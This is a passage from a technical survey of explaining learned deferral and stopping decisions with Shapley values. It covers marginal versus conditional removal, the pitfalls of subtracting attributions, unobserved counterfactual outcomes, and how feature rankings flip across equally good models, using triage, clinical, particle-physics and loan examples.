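The difference is 4A + 2C − 1.5, the same g as before. When all four inputs are yes, marginal removal gives these shares:

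| Input | Worth of acting | Worth of deferring | Value of deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (model unsure) | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| B (second model disagrees) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (specialist free) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D (severe case) | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Total | −3.5 | −0.5 | 3 |

Severity correctly has an attribution of zero for the value of deferral, because it lowers both options equally. But a severe case turns out 3 worse whatever the system does, which is more than a free specialist ever adds, so the zero does not mean that severity is unimportant to the people involved.

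The last column also doesn't show that A and C work in different ways. Low confidence favors deferral by lowering the value of the model's own answer, while a free specialist raises the value of the handover. If both formulas still held after a change, making the first model more reliable, and so less often unsure, would improve results and reduce deferrals. Having specialists free more often would mainly improve cases that the system already defers, by 2 each. It would also add deferrals when the model is confident, but these would gain only 0.5 each. Shares of 2 and 1 for the difference don't show these effects, so analysts who have both value estimates should publish all three columns.

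Subtracting the attributions can give the wrong answer if the analyst explains each model against its own training cases. Suppose 80% of previously deferred cases were severe, compared with 20% of the others. For a severe case, D's share of the worth of deferring is then −3 × (1 − 0.8) = −0.6, and its share of the worth of acting is −3 × (1 − 0.2) = −2.4. Subtracting gives D a credit of 1.8, even though the difference between deferring and acting doesn't depend on D. This mistake is easy to make with T-learners because each model has a different training set, and SHAP's path-dependent mode takes its background from the training cases.

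Estimation errors can also give a feature credit it shouldn't have. If the two fitted models estimate the coefficient of severity (D) as −2.7 for deferring and −3.2 for acting, their difference contains a false 0.5D term, and D gets a global score of 0.25, a quarter of C's. Each model could still predict well, because an error of a few tenths is small relative to an effect of 3, but the errors matter more in the difference, where the true effect is zero.

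Subtracting one option's global score from the other's also doesn't give the global score for the difference between them, because global scores leave out whether a feature raised or lowered the value. If severity lowered the value of acting by 3 and raised the value of deferring by 3, it would score 1.5 for each option and 3 for the difference, but subtracting the two options' scores would give 0.

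### A second model of who gets deferred

Gutman and colleagues applied their method to patients hospitalized with acute heart failure who developed a kidney injury. Doctors had to choose between reducing a patient's diuretics, which favors the kidneys, and maintaining or increasing them, which favors the heart. The data covered 2,157 hospital stays and about 200 features, and the main outcome was how far a blood measure of kidney function returned toward its level at admission.

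The system declines to give a recommendation when doctors have nearly always treated similar patients the same way, because the records then contain little about the alternative. It also declines when the uncertainty interval for the treatment effect includes zero, because either treatment could be better. The researchers did not estimate whether doctors do better than the system on these patients. When they calculated what a policy would achieve, they assumed that deferred patients would have the outcomes already in the records.

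The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict which patients the system would defer, then ran SHAP on this second model to describe the deferred group. They report that deferred patients had lower peaks in creatinine (the kidney measure), more variable kidney function and a smaller share of first admissions (51.7% against 58.4%). The SHAP values show which features the second model uses to distinguish deferred patients from the rest, but not how the system estimated the treatment effect or its uncertainty. They describe the deferral rule only to the extent that the second model reproduces it.

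A linear model can miss the main reason for deferral. Suppose one feature, spread evenly from −2 to 2, equals the estimated treatment effect, and the uncertainty is always plus or minus 1. The system then defers patients whose value lies between −1 and 1. High and low values both lead to a recommendation, so a logistic regression that predicts deferral from this feature gives it a weight of zero, even though the feature alone determines deferral. A decision tree, which Gutman and colleagues list as an alternative for describing such groups, could find both boundaries.

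The opposite puzzle appears in their results. The last sodium reading is first in their table of the 20 features with the largest SHAP values, yet its average is 137.8 in both groups. The explanation may be another feature in the table from the same blood test, a high percentile of each patient's sodium readings. If the model gave the two features opposite weights, it would be responding to the difference between them, and "sodium matters" would be a poor summary of what it had learned.

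### Predicting errors instead of gains

*L2D-Clinical* uses a formula to decide which texts to pass from a small language model to a large one. The formula estimates the probability that the small model is wrong, so its weights show what predicts the small model's errors, which is different from what predicts a gain from deferring.

The paper's accuracy figures reveal the size of this difference. On 500 test sentences about adverse drug events, the small model was right 474 times and the large model 417 times. An ideal system that always chose the correct model when the two disagreed would have been right 484 times. These totals determine how the errors overlap:

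| Small model | Large model | Sentences | Effect of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 407 | none |
| wrong | right | 10 | corrects an error |
| right | wrong | 67 | adds an error |
| wrong | wrong | 16 | none |

A perfect predictor of the small model's errors would flag 26 sentences, but deferral would help with only 10 of them. The training labels don't distinguish those 10 from the other 16. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the combined system its best score. This threshold limits how often the system defers, but the cases are still ranked by probability of error. The combined system was right 479 times, so it achieved half of the possible improvement. Because the researchers had answers from both models, they could instead have trained the formula to predict where the large model would do better.

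In this two-class task, the formula's three leading inputs all come from a single probability, p, for the favored class. The confidence is p, the margin between the two classes is 2p − 1, and the entropy is also a function of p. When p is 0.9, the margin is 0.8 and the entropy is 0.33. Changing one of these inputs while holding the others fixed produces a combination that the small model could never output. Here an analyst can avoid the general problem of dividing credit among related inputs by treating all three as one feature category, the small model's stated probability.

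*L2D-Clinical* rescales every input to the same average and spread, which makes confidence and margin identical columns in the two-class task. A regression with the paper's penalty on large weights must give identical columns the same weight. The paper reports −0.54 for confidence and −0.71 for margin, so either the features or the published weights must differ from the paper's description. The text features are easier to interpret. Explicit causal language such as "caused by" has a weight of −0.38, so it lowers the predicted probability of an error.

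### Deciding whether to keep computing

A model can also postpone its answer to do more computation. Berghaus, Zela and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping*, study models that choose among fixed answers. They trained these models to run a middle block of layers between one and four times before answering. A small controller looks at each question before the loop starts and estimates the probability of a correct answer for each number of passes. It chooses the number with the highest value of

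estimated probability of a correct answer − 0.005 × (number of passes − 1)

An extra pass must therefore raise the estimated probability by more than half a percentage point. To fit the controller, the researchers ran every development question with one, two, three and four passes, so they knew the results of both stopping early and continuing.

One test set, StepGame, consists of short stories about the relative positions of objects. Answering a question requires combining a chain of statements, and the remaining statements are irrelevant. These are the results for one of the models, with the one-pass accuracy from a version trained without the loop:

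| Statements in the chain | Accuracy, one pass | Accuracy, four passes | Average passes chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 97.9% | 2.64 |
| 2 | 89.8% | 93.1% | 3.17 |
| 3 | 71.2% | 91.6% | 3.46 |
| 4 | 57.8% | 80.8% | 3.65 |
| 5 | 57.3% | 76.6% | 3.76 |
| 6–10 | 47.0% | 70.4% | 3.89 |

The number of passes the controller uses depends mostly on the length of the story. It uses one pass for stories with a single statement and four for stories with seven or more. Among stories of equal length, the number hardly differs between long and short chains. Long chains occur in long stories, so the average number of passes rises down the table and the controller seems to respond to chain length.

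Berghaus and colleagues calculated exact Shapley values for the controller's predicted gain from using four passes instead of one. They first grouped its inputs into four blocks: summaries of the model's internal state for the story and for the answer options, the length of the input, and the number of options. They filled in unknown blocks from 100 background questions. The two summaries received almost all the credit and the length input almost none, although the controller's choices follow length closely, so the summaries must carry information about length. The attribution correctly shows where the controller gets its information, but a reader could wrongly conclude that length hardly affects its choices.

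The researchers then treated each sentence as a player and removed a player by deleting its sentence. Sentences in the chain and irrelevant sentences received almost equal shares of the predicted gain. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The same procedure reached an AUC of 0.82 when applied to the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so the model distinguishes relevant sentences much better than its controller does. Deleting any sentence also shortens the story, which would explain why a controller that responds to length gives every sentence similar credit. These Shapley results come from one training run, but the controller's actual choices support them. The results also suggest that the controller would waste computation on long stories with short chains.

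The predicted gain is a difference between two probabilities, so the subtraction result applies here too. The gain can be near zero because one pass already suffices or because even four passes would fail. These cases need different responses, and separate attributions for the two probabilities could distinguish them.

### The branch nobody observed

None of these attributions can show whether an estimated gain is right, because they are calculated without actual outcomes. An analyst can compare an ordinary forecast with what happened, but a gain from deferring is harder to check because each case usually follows only one branch. If a doctor reduced a patient's diuretics, for example, there is no recorded outcome for that patient under the higher dose.

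An error in the estimated gain can leave every share unchanged. Suppose half of the triage cases have a complication that is not recorded in the inputs and is unrelated to them. It lowers the result by 4 whether or not the system defers, so the true value of deferral is still 4A + 2C − 1.5. Before the system existed, staff noticed the complication and sent exactly those cases to specialists. A model fitted to the deferred cases therefore predicts a result of 4.5 + 2C − 3D, while a model fitted to the others predicts 10 − 4A − 3D. Each model is accurate on new cases from its own group, but the difference between them is 4A + 2C − 5.5, which is 4 too low in every case.

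The resulting system defers only when A and C are both yes, so it defers in a quarter of cases instead of three quarters, and the policy gain falls from 1.875 to 1.125. When all the inputs are yes, SHAP still assigns 2 to A and 1 to C, because the error is entirely in the constant, which cancels out when SHAP subtracts the average estimate. If staff had behaved differently, the weights on A or C might have been wrong too, and SHAP would still have divided the wrong estimate exactly among the inputs.

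Gutman and colleagues acknowledge that treatment-effect estimates cannot be tested against held-out data, and they warn that more accurate outcome models can produce worse effect estimates. Under the doctors' actual choices, kidney function returned 22.1% of the way to its earlier level. The researchers estimated that this would rise to 45.8% under a policy based on ridge regression (a linear model) and to 40.9% under one based on XGBoost. Although both policies look good on average, the two models disagree about which patients benefit from which treatment: their estimated treatment effects had a correlation of only 0.22 across the training patients. A SHAP plot of either model could seem medically sensible without resolving that disagreement.

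The researchers estimated those policy values partly from patients whose doctors chose what the policy recommends, giving more weight to those whose treatment was unusual for patients like them. This corrects for recorded differences between patients but not for unrecorded ones. They also widened their uncertainty intervals to allow for a limited influence of unrecorded factors on the doctors' choices. That makes the system defer more often, but it's impossible to tell from the data whether the allowance is large enough.

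Sequential Learning-to-Defer has the same difficulty because its records come from experts. They show the outcome of an automated action only if an expert took the same action, so the model of the environment has to estimate the other outcomes. *L2D-Clinical* and the study by Berghaus and colleagues could instead run both options on the same question and compare the predicted gain with the real one. After deployment, they could keep making this comparison only by running both options on a random sample of questions.

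When a model defers to a human expert, the operator can defer some cases at random, where that is ethical, and group all cases into bands by predicted gain. Within each band, the average outcome of the randomly deferred cases minus that of the randomly kept cases estimates the true average gain. This tests whether the predictions are right on average for similar cases, but it can't show what would have happened in any one case under the other choice.

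### Stopping rules that people can read directly

Ciocan and Mišić learn the stopping rule directly as a small decision tree, so there is no estimated continuation value to explain. Each split tests a feature of the current state, and each leaf is labeled "stop" or "go". Their method starts with a single leaf and repeatedly adds the split that most improves the average reward over a set of recorded or simulated histories, until no split raises that average enough.

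Finding the best tree is harder than in ordinary classification. Whether to stop at one leaf depends on the other leaves, because a history that has already stopped never reaches a later decision. Ciocan and Mišić prove that even three simplified versions of the problem are NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast exact method for them. Their step-by-step search can therefore miss the best tree, but it produced simple rules that outperformed Longstaff and Schwartz's method in tests on options that the holder can exercise on any of several dates. They also prove that a deep enough tree can come as close as desired to the best policy, though a very deep tree would be hard to read.

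The triage policy fits in a tree with two splits: defer if A is yes; otherwise defer if C is yes; otherwise decide now. The tree shows more clearly than Shapley values do that C matters only when A is no and that the policy never uses B or D, and it doesn't require choosing a removal rule or background data. However, it doesn't show how much deferral gains in each case. The gain is 0.5 in some cases and 4.5 in others, and an operator who must cut deferrals would need to know which cases gain least.

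A readable rule, like an opaque one, can also be wrong because the records it was learned from don't show what the other choice would have led to. Option pricing is an unusually easy case because one investor's decision to exercise an option normally doesn't affect the share price, so a single price history shows what exercising on each date would have paid. Transplant records, however, don't show what would have happened if a patient who accepted an organ had waited. Doctors could easily read and criticize a decision tree learned from these records, but its advice would still depend on assumptions about the outcomes of patients who made the other choice.

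## How correlated features change the division of credit

In the triage example, marginal removal gives B (the second model's disagreement) no credit, while conditional removal gives it credit for the information it carries about A (the first model's low confidence). Researchers dispute which is right, and much of the dispute is about what it means for a feature to be unknown.

### Two ways to average over unknown features

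Let f be the model, x the case to explain and S a coalition of known features. Both removal rules average the model's output over the sets of values, r, that the unknown features can take:

marginal payoff of S = sum over r of P(r) × f(known values from x, r)

conditional payoff of S = sum over r of P(r | known values from x) × f(known values from x, r)

P(r) is the proportion of all cases in which the unknown features have the values r. The conditional probability is that proportion among the cases that match x on the known features. Marginal removal keeps the relations among the unknown features, because r is a complete set of their values. It breaks only their relation to the known features.

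If the features are independent, the known values carry no information about the others, so the two probabilities are equal. Every coalition then has the same payoff under both rules, and every feature has the same Shapley value. For a particular model, the two payoff functions can also agree when some features are correlated. For example, if a triage system used only C (a free specialist), each feature would get the same share under both rules, however closely A and B were related. Sarpong and Commey write that the payoff functions agree only when the features are independent, which is right if they have to agree for every possible model.

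### The triage case under both rules

When A, B and C are all 1, g is 4.5 and the shares must total 3. If only B is known, marginal removal does not use the correlation between A and B, so the payoff is the overall average of g, 1.5. Conditional removal averages g over only the cases where B is 1. A is also 1 in 90% of these cases, and the payoff is 3.1.

| Known inputs | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
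|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A and B | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A and C | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B and C | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| A, B and C | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Conditional and marginal removal give different payoffs only when B is known and A is not. Under conditional removal, B adds 1.6 if it comes before A and nothing if it comes after. Each happens in half of the orders, so B's share is 0.8. A adds 2 if it comes before B and 0.4 if it comes after, for a share of 1.2. C adds 1 in every order, so its share is 1. Under marginal removal, the shares of A, B and C are 2, 0 and 1.

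B's credit comes entirely out of A's, and it grows as the two inputs agree more often. If they agreed with probability p, the shares in this case would be 3 − 2p for A and 2p − 1 for B. If they always agreed, all three inputs would get 1, so an input the formula doesn't use would get as much credit as each input it does use.

The two inputs sometimes differ. If A is 1 and B is 0, learning B first lowers the expected g, so B gets −0.8 and A gets 2.8. Marginal removal still gives B 0 and A 2. A's larger share makes sense as a description of information, because learning A more than reverses the drop in expected g from learning B.

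Conditional removal also gives B credit for the action. The system defers in 95% of cases where B is 1, compared with 75% of all cases. B's share of the probability of deferring rises from 0 to about 0.07, and the shares of A and C fall from 0.125 to about 0.09 each.

An analyst who left B out of the calculation would get conditional shares of 2 for A and 1 for C, so these shares depend on which features the analyst includes. In "True to the Model or True to the Data?", Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a US health survey. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit and the other features became relatively less important. They point out that this can help to detect bias, since a lender's model may depend on a sensitive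 attribute through its correlates even if the lender excluded the attribute itself. Because the shares depend on which features are included, anyone who publishes them should list every feature in the calculation, including those the model never receives.

### Setting an input or observing it

The best-known defence of marginal removal comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers entered into a model. A patient's height and weight are related, but a clerk can change the weight in the patient's record without changing the height. Only the numbers in the record cause the model's output. To measure the effect of one of these numbers, we should therefore set it and let the others vary as they usually do. The marginal payoff is exactly the average output after such an intervention.

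In the triage system, observing that B is 1 is a reason to expect that A is 1 too, but setting B to 1 reveals nothing about A and leaves g unchanged. Janzing and colleagues conclude that conditional removal does not distinguish observing a value from setting it. In their simplest example, a model has two inputs that always match, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and returns the first. Conditional removal gives the second input half of the credit, although the model never uses it. They wrote the paper partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional payoff more accurately.

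Their argument does not depend on knowing causes outside the computer. This is a strength, but it also means the argument can show how changing a number in the patient's record would affect the prediction without showing how losing weight would affect the patient.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal, so *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) treats the marginal version as an approximation and measures its errors. In a test with ten correlated, skewed features, standard KernelSHAP, which ignores the dependence between features, had an average error of 1.182. The best method that estimated the conditional distributions reduced this to 0.199. TreeSHAP, which is supposed to account for some of the dependence, was hardly more accurate than KernelSHAP, with an error of 1.181.

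The choice of attribution method can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on bank customers' account activity to predict mortgage default, and attributed its predictions to groups of related features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under standard KernelSHAP. The two methods agreed closely on features that were almost independent of all the others.

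Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, and theirs favored marginal removal. But each group judged the results by its own method's definition. Aas and colleagues took the conditional Shapley values as correct. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took as correct each coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is the marginal share. These experiments are useful for checking software, but they can't show which definition to use.

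### Outputs for inputs that never occur

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that marginal removal evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs. With images of handwritten digits, combining values from two images scatters patches of one digit over another. In the triage system, marginal removal creates the same mismatches between A and B as shuffling does. If A and B always agreed in reality, half of the artificial rows for B alone would be impossible.

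Suppose they do always agree, and training happens to produce this formula:

g = 14A − 10B + 2C − 1.5

Since A equals B in every real case, the result always equals 4A + 2C − 1.5, so no test on real cases can distinguish the two systems. Yet when all inputs are 1, marginal removal gives A, B and C shares of 7, −5 and 1 under the new formula and 2, 0 and 1 under the old one. Conditional removal gives each input a share of 1 under both formulas. Frye and colleagues show that this holds generally. Whenever the features satisfy a fixed relation such as A = B, many different formulas give the same outputs on real data, and conditional removal gives the same shares for all of them, while marginal removal does not.

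Both sides can use this example. The −5 doesn't help explain any decision the new system will make under normal conditions, but it correctly describes the formula. If a fault fixed B at 0, g would jump from 4.5 to 14.5, while the old system would be unaffected. An engineer would want to know that in advance.

The output of the example's linear formula is easy to work out for any input, but a neural network is less predictable. Training adjusts the network's outputs only for the inputs in the training data, and ordinary tests measure its performance on more inputs of the same kind. Its output for an impossible input is an extrapolation, a side effect of training that nobody chose or checked, and a marginal payoff can consist largely of such outputs. A developer can also mislead an explainer that relies on artificial inputs by building a model that behaves differently on them than on real ones.

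Learned decision policies are especially prone to this problem because the rules of an environment often exclude most combinations of feature values. In Tic-Tac-Toe, for example, combining squares from two real positions can produce a board with four crosses and no noughts. A policy that learned by playing has never encountered such a board, and its move there cannot be tested in any game. This is the main reason Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional removal for SVERL. They argue that nobody can interpret the changes in behavior that a Shapley value compares if some of that behavior is a response to an undefined state.

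When conditional removal is used to explain a policy, the division of credit depends partly on the policy itself and on the starting states, because both affect which states occur and therefore which features are correlated. In the road-sign example, distance would get less credit for the first turn if the car also started from places where 10-mile signs point left, even though the car's program would be the same. An analyst should therefore report the starting states along with the shares.

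Frye and colleagues also measured how often marginal removal gives a wrong explanation. They generated 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features. In 99% of the cases, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden binary variable. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They trained a model that detected the unusual cases without error. A correct explanation of an unusual case should give the five deviating features the five largest shares of credit. Under marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations failed this test with very little noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. Conditional removal failed far less often.

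They attribute the failures to uncontrolled behavior on unrealistic inputs, but the cause seems simpler. Marginal removal compares an unusual case with a background full of artificial unusual cases, so the deviating features no longer stand out. These artificial cases arise from combining a normal "on" case with a normal "off" case, which produces a row with mixed readings. Such a row really is unusual, and the model is right to flag it, so a better-behaved model would not fix the problem.

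Conditional removal avoids these problems only if the analyst knows how the removed features depend on the kept ones. With many features, the analyst has to estimate this dependence, and a poor estimate can reintroduce impossible inputs.

### Several Shapley values for one prediction

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), Sundararajan and Najmi used axioms to examine the same choice. According to Chen and colleagues, the paper proposed an extra condition called Dummy, which requires that an input get zero credit if changing it never changes the model's output. Conditional removal satisfies Shapley's null player axiom, which applies to the payoff function, but violates Dummy, as B's share of 0.8 shows.

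Marginal removal satisfies Dummy but, in their view, has a problem with symmetry. Janzing and colleagues repeat their example, in which a model adds two independent inputs that can each be 1 or 2. Suppose the first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second is 2 in half of them. When both are 2, the first gets a share of 0.1 and the second gets 0.5, although the model treats them identically. Conditional removal gives the same result because the inputs are independent. Janzing and colleagues reply that the shares should differ, because they explain why the output differs from its average, and an input close to its own average contributes little to that difference. The reply is convincing if that difference is what needs explaining, though a reader who expected equal inputs to get equal shares would still be surprised.

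The table compares three common payoff functions. In the first, a single reference value replaces each unknown feature.

| Payoff function | Does an input that the formula ignores always get zero? | Do inputs with the same role and value always get equal credit? | Do models that agree on all real cases get the same shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference value | yes | only if their reference values are equal | no |
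| Marginal removal | yes | no | no |
| Conditional removal | no | no | yes |

No payoff function could give a yes in both the first and last columns. If A and B always agree, a formula that uses only A and one that uses only B have the same outputs on real cases. The first column requires B to get zero when the formula uses only A, and A to get zero when it uses only B. The last column requires the shares to be the same under both formulas, so A and B would both have to get zero, which contradicts their joint credit of 2.

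According to Chen and colleagues, Kumar and others (2020) suggested that having two approaches is an irreconcilable problem for Shapley values as an attribution method. Chen and colleagues disagree, because each approach can be used to answer a meaningful question. Their view is the better one, provided that authors state which removal rule they used.

### Testing the choice on loans and genes

Chen and colleagues supported their position with two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal shares and again by conditional shares, then replaced up to ten features with average values, one at a time, in each order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional ranking.

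With this kind of model, the result is mostly arithmetic, because a feature's marginal share is exactly how much replacing its value with the average lowers the log-odds. The experiment shows why a rejected applicant would want marginal shares, since changing a feature that the lender's formula ignores achieves nothing. But it assumes that applicants can change one feature while all the others stay fixed, and someone who closes several bank accounts may change other entries in the file too.

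The second experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response by summing the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and adding noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by their conditional shares recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by their marginal shares, because conditional removal gives credit to useful genes that the lasso dropped. It also gives credit to genes that are only correlated with useful ones, so the ranking is better suited to choosing genes for further experiments than to identifying causes.

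Marginal shares did about as well when the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. For this purpose, a researcher can account for correlation when fitting the model instead of when calculating the shares.

The two rules can even disagree about the sign of a share. Frye and colleagues describe a pattern in medical data in which severely ill patients get more intensive treatment and die more often, although treatment slightly lowers the death rate at any given severity. For a patient who received intensive treatment, marginal removal gives treatment a negative share of the predicted risk, in line with the model's formula. Under conditional removal, adding treatment before severity raises the expected risk, because treatment suggests that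 the patient is severely ill, while adding it after severity lowers the risk slightly. If the first effect is larger, treatment gets a positive share, which a doctor might misread as evidence of harm.

Frye and colleagues use the same pattern to argue against marginal removal. They calculate a global score by dividing the probability that the model gives to the correct outcome among the features, so that each gets a share of the model's accuracy. Marginal removal gives treatment a negative score, which suggests that the feature makes the model less accurate. On real patients it doesn't, and the conditional score is positive. Marginal removal is therefore better for showing how this model responds to treatment, while conditional removal better measures how much the treatment information improves its accuracy.

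### Quark and gluon jets

In particle physics, researchers can compare attributions with well-established theory. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce sprays of particles called jets, each of which starts from a quark or a gluon. Gluons radiate more than quarks, so gluon jets usually contain more particles and are wider. Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026), in *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, trained a small neural network to distinguish simulated quark jets from simulated gluon jets using four measurements: the number of particles, the width of the jet, how unevenly the particles share the momentum, and a measure that combines the energies and separations of pairs of particles.

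They explained this network with SHAP under marginal removal. A low particle count pushed the score towards "quark", as theory predicts. But a narrow width pushed it towards "gluon", even though narrow jets are typical of quarks.

Vent and colleagues blame the correlation between width and particle number. They argue that the network has learned that a narrow jet with many particles is probably a gluon jet, while SHAP fills in the number of particles as if it were unrelated to the width. They replaced the width with a ratio of two angular measurements that is much less closely related to the number of particles, and trained a new network. Its AUC was slightly higher (0.872 compared with 0.863), and the shares of the new measurement were easy to interpret.

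Other choices of inputs also changed the explanation. In a network with a different set of correlated inputs, the pair measure's shares reversed direction, although its physical meaning was the same. In the original network, the pair measure ranked above the number of particles, which is the most informative measurement according to theory and the researchers' other analyses. With three nearly uncorrelated inputs, the number of particles ranked first. Vent and colleagues therefore recommend removing correlations from the inputs before using SHAP.

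Their evidence that correlated inputs make SHAP charts a poor guide to physics is strong, but it is less clear that SHAP described the network incorrectly. Marginal removal changes only the width in each comparison, so if the network gave narrower jets a higher quark score at every setting of the other three inputs, the narrowest jets would get positive shares. They actually get negative shares, so the network must score narrow jets lower than wider ones for at least some combinations of the other inputs. If those combinations are common among real jets, SHAP has found a real feature of the network, similar to the protective effect of treatment at a given severity. If no real jet has them, the negative sign comes from extrapolation. Plotting the network's score against width for real jets that are similar in the other three measurements would help to decide between these explanations.

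Changing the inputs also means explaining a different network. That's fine for researchers who want to learn which measurements distinguish quarks from gluons, but not for someone who has to explain a system already in use. Even the original chart in this study described a small network built for the purpose. The researchers ultimately wanted to understand ParticleNet, a more accurate network that works directly with the particles in each jet.

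### Correlation and the order of features

Conditional removal doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou (2022) studied linear models with normally distributed features, where conditional shares can be calculated exactly. With two features, they call one more influential if knowing it alone brings the expected prediction closer to the actual prediction. They found that the Shapley value sometimes ranks the less influential feature first, and that the range of inputs where this happens grows with the correlation.

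One of their models computes 1.5x₁ + x₂, where both features have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 2, the model predicts 0.5. The table follows from their definitions.

| Correlation | Expected prediction from x₁ alone | Expected prediction from x₂ alone | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −1.9 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | −2.1 | 3.8 | −2.7 | 3.2 |

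At a correlation of 0.2, x₂ alone comes slightly closer to 0.5 and has the larger share of the credit. At 0.6, x₁ alone comes closer (it misses by 2.6, while x₂ misses by 3.3), but x₂ still has the larger share. The Shapley ranking for this model is wrong in about 2.5% of all cases at a correlation of 0.2 and about 9% at 0.6. Higher correlation makes wrong rankings more frequent, but they remain uncommon with two features.

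Kwon and Zou trace the problem to how the Shapley value combines a feature's contributions. It first averages what the feature adds to coalitions of each size, then gives every size the same weight. Correlated features add a lot to small coalitions and little to large ones, as the triage case with A = B = C = 1 shows under conditional removal:

| Number of inputs already known | A adds | B adds | C adds |
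|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

The order of the inputs depends on the row. A comes first and C last when no other input is known, but C comes first when all the others are known.

WeightedSHAP tries several sets of weights and keeps the one that scores best on a measure of quality chosen by the user. Kwon and Zou reveal the features in order of importance and add up how far the expected prediction is from the actual one after each step, so lower is better. In a simulation with 100 features and a correlation of 0.6 between every pair, the Shapley value scored 1.65 and WeightedSHAP scored 0.77. Using only what each feature adds to all the others scored 1.49, but those contributions are the hardest to estimate accurately.

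Part of that advantage is built in, because WeightedSHAP optimizes the measure used to judge it. Equal weights are among its options, so it can't do worse than the Shapley value on that measure. A fairer test is whether its top features also predict the true outcomes well, which the method doesn't optimize directly. On several real datasets, they did. On a fraud dataset, its top 14 features reached an AUC of 0.995, which the Shapley ranking didn't reach with any number of features.

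Equal weights aren't always worse, though. In the triage case, the Shapley values give the order A, C, B, which is the best order by Kwon and Zou's measure. When only A is known, the expected value of g is 1 below its actual value, and adding C closes the gap. Ranking by the top row of the table would put B second, where it adds nothing. Ranking by the row for two known inputs would put C first, which leaves a gap of 2 after the first step.

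Unequal weights also violate the efficiency axiom. With all the weight on the row for two known inputs, the shares in the triage case would be 0.4, 0 and 1, which add up to 1.4, although g is 3 above its average. WeightedSHAP can produce a better ranking, but its numbers no longer divide the prediction among the features.

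## Why equally good models give different importance rankings

An importance ranking can change even if the removal rule stays the same, because training can produce different models that fit the same data equally well. If A (the first model's low confidence) and B (the second model's disagreement) are equal in every real case, the three triage formulas below give the same value of deferral in all of those cases. The shares are calculated at A = B = C = 1 under marginal removal.

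| Formula | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4A + 2C − 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2A + 2B + 2C − 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4B + 2C − 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Accidents of training may therefore determine which formula, and which ranking, the operator gets.

### The impossibility theorem

*The Attribution Impossibility*, from May 2026, states this problem as a theorem about global rankings. It defines three properties of a ranking. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives that feature a higher importance score. It is stable if it is the same for every model under consideration. It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

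The theorem assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, some good model gives the first a higher score and another good model gives the second a higher score. The paper calls this the Rashomon property.

Suppose, for contradiction, that a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it must put one of A and B above the other, say A above B. Because it is stable, it does so for every model, including one that gives B the higher score. But to be faithful to that model, it must put B above A, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking puts B above A.

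The researchers verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematics, but they acknowledge in an appendix that a fixed ranking trivially cannot agree with models that disagree with each other. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that equally good models rank features differently, which the paper supports with a symmetry argument. If exchanging two features leaves the data's distribution unchanged, then exchanging their roles in a model produces another model with the same expected error and the two features' scores swapped. A training method with no built-in preference between the features would produce each order half the time.

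Few real features are exactly interchangeable, and the theorem applies even if opposite orders are extremely rare. If one retrained model in 10,000 ranks B above A, no ranking can have all three properties, but most people would still trust the usual order. The formal definition also doesn't require the models with opposite orders to be good. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how often good models rank features in opposite orders.

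### How often rankings flip

The flip rate measures how often retrained models disagree about which of two features is more important, and its maximum is about 50%. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that two measures of size in a breast tumor dataset, with a correlation of 0.98, had a flip rate of 48% across 50 XGBoost models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because the two features differ clearly in importance. Three pairs in a set of Lending Club loans had correlations of up to 0.86 and never flipped.

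A model is more likely to reverse the usual order of two features when the average gap between their importance scores is small relative to how much that gap varies from model to model. If the gap is roughly normally distributed and its mean is one standard deviation, about 16% of models reverse the order. If the mean is two standard deviations, about 2% do.

The paper's main survey covers 77 public datasets. For each, the researchers trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair had a flip rate above 10%, meaning that at least three of the 20 models went against the majority. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The proportion was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

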